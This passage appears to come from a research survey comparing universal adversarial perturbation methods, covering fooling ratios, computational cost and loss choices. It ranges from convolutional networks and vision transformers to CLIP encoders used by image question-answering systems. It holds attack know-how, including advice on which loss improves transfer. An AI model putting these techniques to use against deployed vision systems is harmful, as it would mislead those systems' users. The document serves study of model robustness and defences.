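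NAG's transfer figures are also averages over ten patterns sampled from each generator, and those patterns vary widely in how well they transfer. Patterns computed on VGG-F fooled VGG-16 on 52.9% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. An attacker who relies on transfer can't pick the best pattern, because that would require testing them on the unseen network.

The spread may explain an inconsistency within the paper. Mopuri and colleagues trained one generator on VGG-F, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 together and tested it on CaffeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. It fooled these three networks on 76.4% of images, compared with 71.3% for the generator trained on VGG-16 alone. But the paper's main transfer results for the VGG-16 generator average 64.4% on the same three networks. Training on several networks therefore improved transfer by 5 or 12 points, depending on which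 VGG-16 figure is the baseline.

### Results from re-runs

Comparisons in which one group runs all the methods on the same networks are fairer. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each did this for four of the five methods, with 10,000 images and a budget of 10. The white-box figures below are averages over five networks, and the transfer figures are averages over the 20 pairs of different networks:

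| Method | White-box: Liu | White-box: Zhang | Transfer: Liu | Transfer: Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool-UAP | 79.0% | 69.4% | 41.9% | 39.8% |
| GAP | 78.9% | 81.9% | 50.7% | 52.3% |
| SPGD | 92.8% | 91.7% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| SGA | 95.3% | 94.5% | 62.0% | 61.2% |

The methods rank in the same order in both experiments' transfer tests, and each method's average differs by about two points or less between the experiments. In white-box tests, SGA comes first and SPGD second in both. The results differ on whether GAP beats DeepFool-UAP, as the two methods nearly tied in one experiment and were 12.5 points apart in the other. Most of that difference comes from DeepFool-UAP's white-box results on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, which were about 20 points worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

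Neither set of re-runs includes NAG, so how it ranks against SPGD and SGA is unknown, although its published white-box average is lower than SPGD's in both experiments. Anyone comparing them directly would also have to choose whether to use the average result across NAG's patterns or the result of its best one.

The re-runs are not neutral, because both groups were promoting a new method of their own and neither reports how carefully it tuned the older ones. Running the same code also doesn't guarantee the same result. Zhang and colleagues say they used the official SGA code and settings. But when each group used SGA to compute one pattern on AlexNet and VGG-16 together, the pattern fooled AlexNet on 94.5% of images in Liu and colleagues' experiment and 82.4% in Zhang and colleagues'. On VGG-16, the two results were within two percentage points of each other.

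The averages also depend on which networks a study includes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, VGG-16 and VGG-19 were so similar that SGA patterns computed on one fooled the other on about 93% of images. Without those two pairs, SGA's average transfer falls from 62.0% to 58.5%. On average, SGA patterns from the other four networks fooled VGG-16 on 80.5% of images but ResNet-152 on only 46.3%. A study with more networks like ResNet-152 would report much weaker transfer for every method.

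### Cost, labels and number of patterns

The next table compares what the methods require and produce. Gradient counts are per image for VGG-16, with 10,000 training images. Times are relative to SPGD on the same network. A dash means the counts or timings don't include that method.

| Method | Patterns from one run | Label needed for each image | Image gradients | Time relative to SPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
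| DeepFool-UAP | one | predicted | varies with the images | 6.4 |
| SPGD | one | true or predicted | 200,000 | 1 |
| SGA | one | predicted | 800,000 | 3.2 |
| GAP | one | true, or none with the least-likely-class loss | – | – |
| NAG | any number | predicted | about 1.2 to 1.4 million | – |

The time for DeepFool-UAP comes from Shafahi and colleagues' comparison with 5,000 images, and the time for SGA from Zhang and colleagues. The count for NAG is an estimate that leaves out the computation inside the generator. Training stopped improving after 60 to 70 passes, and each image contributes two gradients per pass, one with its own pattern and one with a shuffled pattern.

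By this count, training NAG takes as much computation as making six or seven patterns with SPGD. An attacker who needs only one pattern has no reason to do that much computation, but someone who wants hundreds of patterns to train a defence might. The comparison holds only if repeated SPGD runs would give patterns varied enough for that purpose.

NAG may also need more training images. Its white-box fooling ratio on ResNet-152 was 61.5% with 1,000 images and 87.2% with 10,000, and it was still rising at 50,000.

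Labels hardly separate the methods in practice, since all five can work with the network's own outputs.

### The 2023 comparative evaluation

Weng and colleagues took a different approach to fairness, keeping the optimisation the same and changing only the loss, so they compared losses rather than the five methods as published. When they optimised δ directly, they used a procedure similar to SPGD, but with Adam in place of the sign step. They made five passes over 20,000 images in batches of 20, or 100,000 image gradients, half as many as in Liu and colleagues' SPGD runs. Their generator results are for image-dependent perturbations, so they don't apply to NAG or to GAP's universal version.

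The choice of loss had a large effect on transfer. The table gives the average fooling ratio on four other networks for patterns that Weng and colleagues optimised directly with ImageNet photographs:

| What the loss does | From ResNet-50 | From VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the scores with and without δ dissimilar (cosine) | 71.3% | 64.1% |
| Lowers the probability of the original label (cross-entropy) | 59.9% | 52.8% |
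| Moves towards the least likely class | 57.3% | 52.0% |
| Lowers the original label's score below its strongest rival's | 57.0% | 43.6% |
| Raises activity in the hidden layers | 35.1% | 45.3% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the cosine loss improved transfer by about 11 points from either network, nearly twice the average gain from replacing SPGD with SGA in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The studies used different networks, so the sizes of the gains are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that an attacker should consider changing the loss before switching to SGA, which takes more computation. The evaluation doesn't include SGA with the cosine loss, so it doesn't show whether the two gains would add up.

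Weng and colleagues also tested patterns from an ordinary ResNet-50 on versions of that network trained to be more robust. The pattern computed with cross-entropy fooled the ordinary network on 91.8% of images. It fooled a network trained against tailored ℓ∞ perturbations on only 12.6%, close to the 8–10% reported for random perturbations. The second figure measures transfer, because they didn't compute a new pattern for the defended network. An attacker with that network's weights would probably do better.

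Defences can also remove the differences between methods. Zhang and colleagues tested SPGD and SGA against three ways of cleaning an image before classification. With JPEG compression, SGA's average fooling ratio was 78.6% and SPGD's was 67.7%. With a network trained to remove perturbations, SGA averaged 49.7% and SPGD 49.4%. With a diffusion model, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it, both averaged 37.8%. The cleaning itself may cause part of that 37.8%, because it could change some predicted labels even without an attack.

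### Vision transformers

All the rankings so far are for convolutional networks, most of them published between 2012 and 2016. A vision transformer instead divides an image into patches and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them, so even its early layers can relate distant parts of the image.

Zhang and colleagues computed patterns on four transformers, two from the original ViT family and two from DeiT, a related family. They then tested the patterns on the same five convolutional networks as before. The comparison includes SPGD and SGA, along with DM-UAP and Li and colleagues' AT-UAP:

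| Source network | SPGD | SGA | AT-UAP | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 40.5% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 54.6% |
| ViT-L | 30.1% | 39.2% | 45.1% | 50.0% |
| DeiT-S | 30.8% | 42.9% | 49.1% | 53.1% |
| DeiT-B | 32.8% | 35.9% | 36.6% | 39.5% |

SGA again did better than SPGD, by 3 to 12 points, but AT-UAP beat SGA with each of the four transformers as the source network. Between the older convolutional networks, SGA had transferred better on average, with 61.2% against AT-UAP's 57.7%.

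These results show little about how vulnerable transformers are. Zhang and colleagues report neither white-box fooling ratios on the four transformers nor results for patterns computed on convolutional networks and tested on transformers. Their comparison also omits DeepFool-UAP, GAP and NAG.

Two other studies attack transformers, but neither helps to rank the five methods. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* uses an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. It keeps a population of patterns, combines the most successful ones and changes some of their values at random. After 64 rounds, the perturbation reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet. The transformer lost the least accuracy, but it is only one network. The algorithm also penalises large patterns instead of enforcing the usual budget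 of 10, so its results aren't comparable with those of the five methods.

Çağatan and colleagues found no general robustness advantage for transformers or ResNets. Among networks trained without labels, transformers were more robust than ResNets when trained with DINO but less robust when trained with MoCo v3. This finding covers both tailored and universal attacks. The study groups universal attacks together and does not rank the methods that produce them.

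### Newer convolutional networks and CLIP

Tests on convolutional networks have expanded only a little. Lee and colleagues compare their data-free method with SGA and extend their own tests to DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3-Large, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. The newest of these, MobileNet-v3, dates from 2019. Recent work on universal perturbations also uses ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers, but as part of CLIP rather than as an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

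CLIP models are trained on pairs of images and captions. One encoder turns images into vectors, another does the same for text, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. To classify a photograph, the model compares the photograph's vector with those of the class names. Many systems that answer questions about images use a CLIP image encoder, so a pattern that disrupts the encoder may affect them too.

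*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) computes a universal perturbation δ on many CLIP encoders. The loss is the cosine similarity between an image's vectors with and without δ. After each batch, the method changes δ by a sign step of half a brightness level to lower this similarity, then clips δ to a budget of 12 levels. This is the same update as in SPGD, with a different loss.

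Their main addition is a way of using many encoders without computing gradients for all of them at every step. The method scores each encoder i by

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

and uses those with the highest scores. R_i is a running average of the similarity that remains under attack, so it is high for encoders that δ doesn't yet fool. The second term favours encoders that the method has rarely used, where nᵢ is the number of times it has picked encoder i and n is the total number of picks. After 100 picks, an encoder with R = 0.6 that the method has used 30 times scores 1.15. One with R = 0.3 that it has used five times scores 1.66, so the method picks the second encoder first, even though δ already fools it better. The smallest version uses 4 of 16 encoders at each step and the largest 16 of 64.

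Huang and colleagues report that one pattern transfers across encoders, data sets and tasks, including image captioning and answering questions about pictures, and that it transfers better when more encoders are available. They compare their method with six others, three designed for image classifiers and three for CLIP. The six don't include DeepFool-UAP, SPGD, SGA, GAP or NAG, so the study doesn't show how any of these five performs on CLIP or on its ConvNeXt encoders. It does offer indirect evidence for SPGD's approach, because Huang and colleagues found, to their surprise, that their simple loss alone performed about as well as the methods designed for CLIP.
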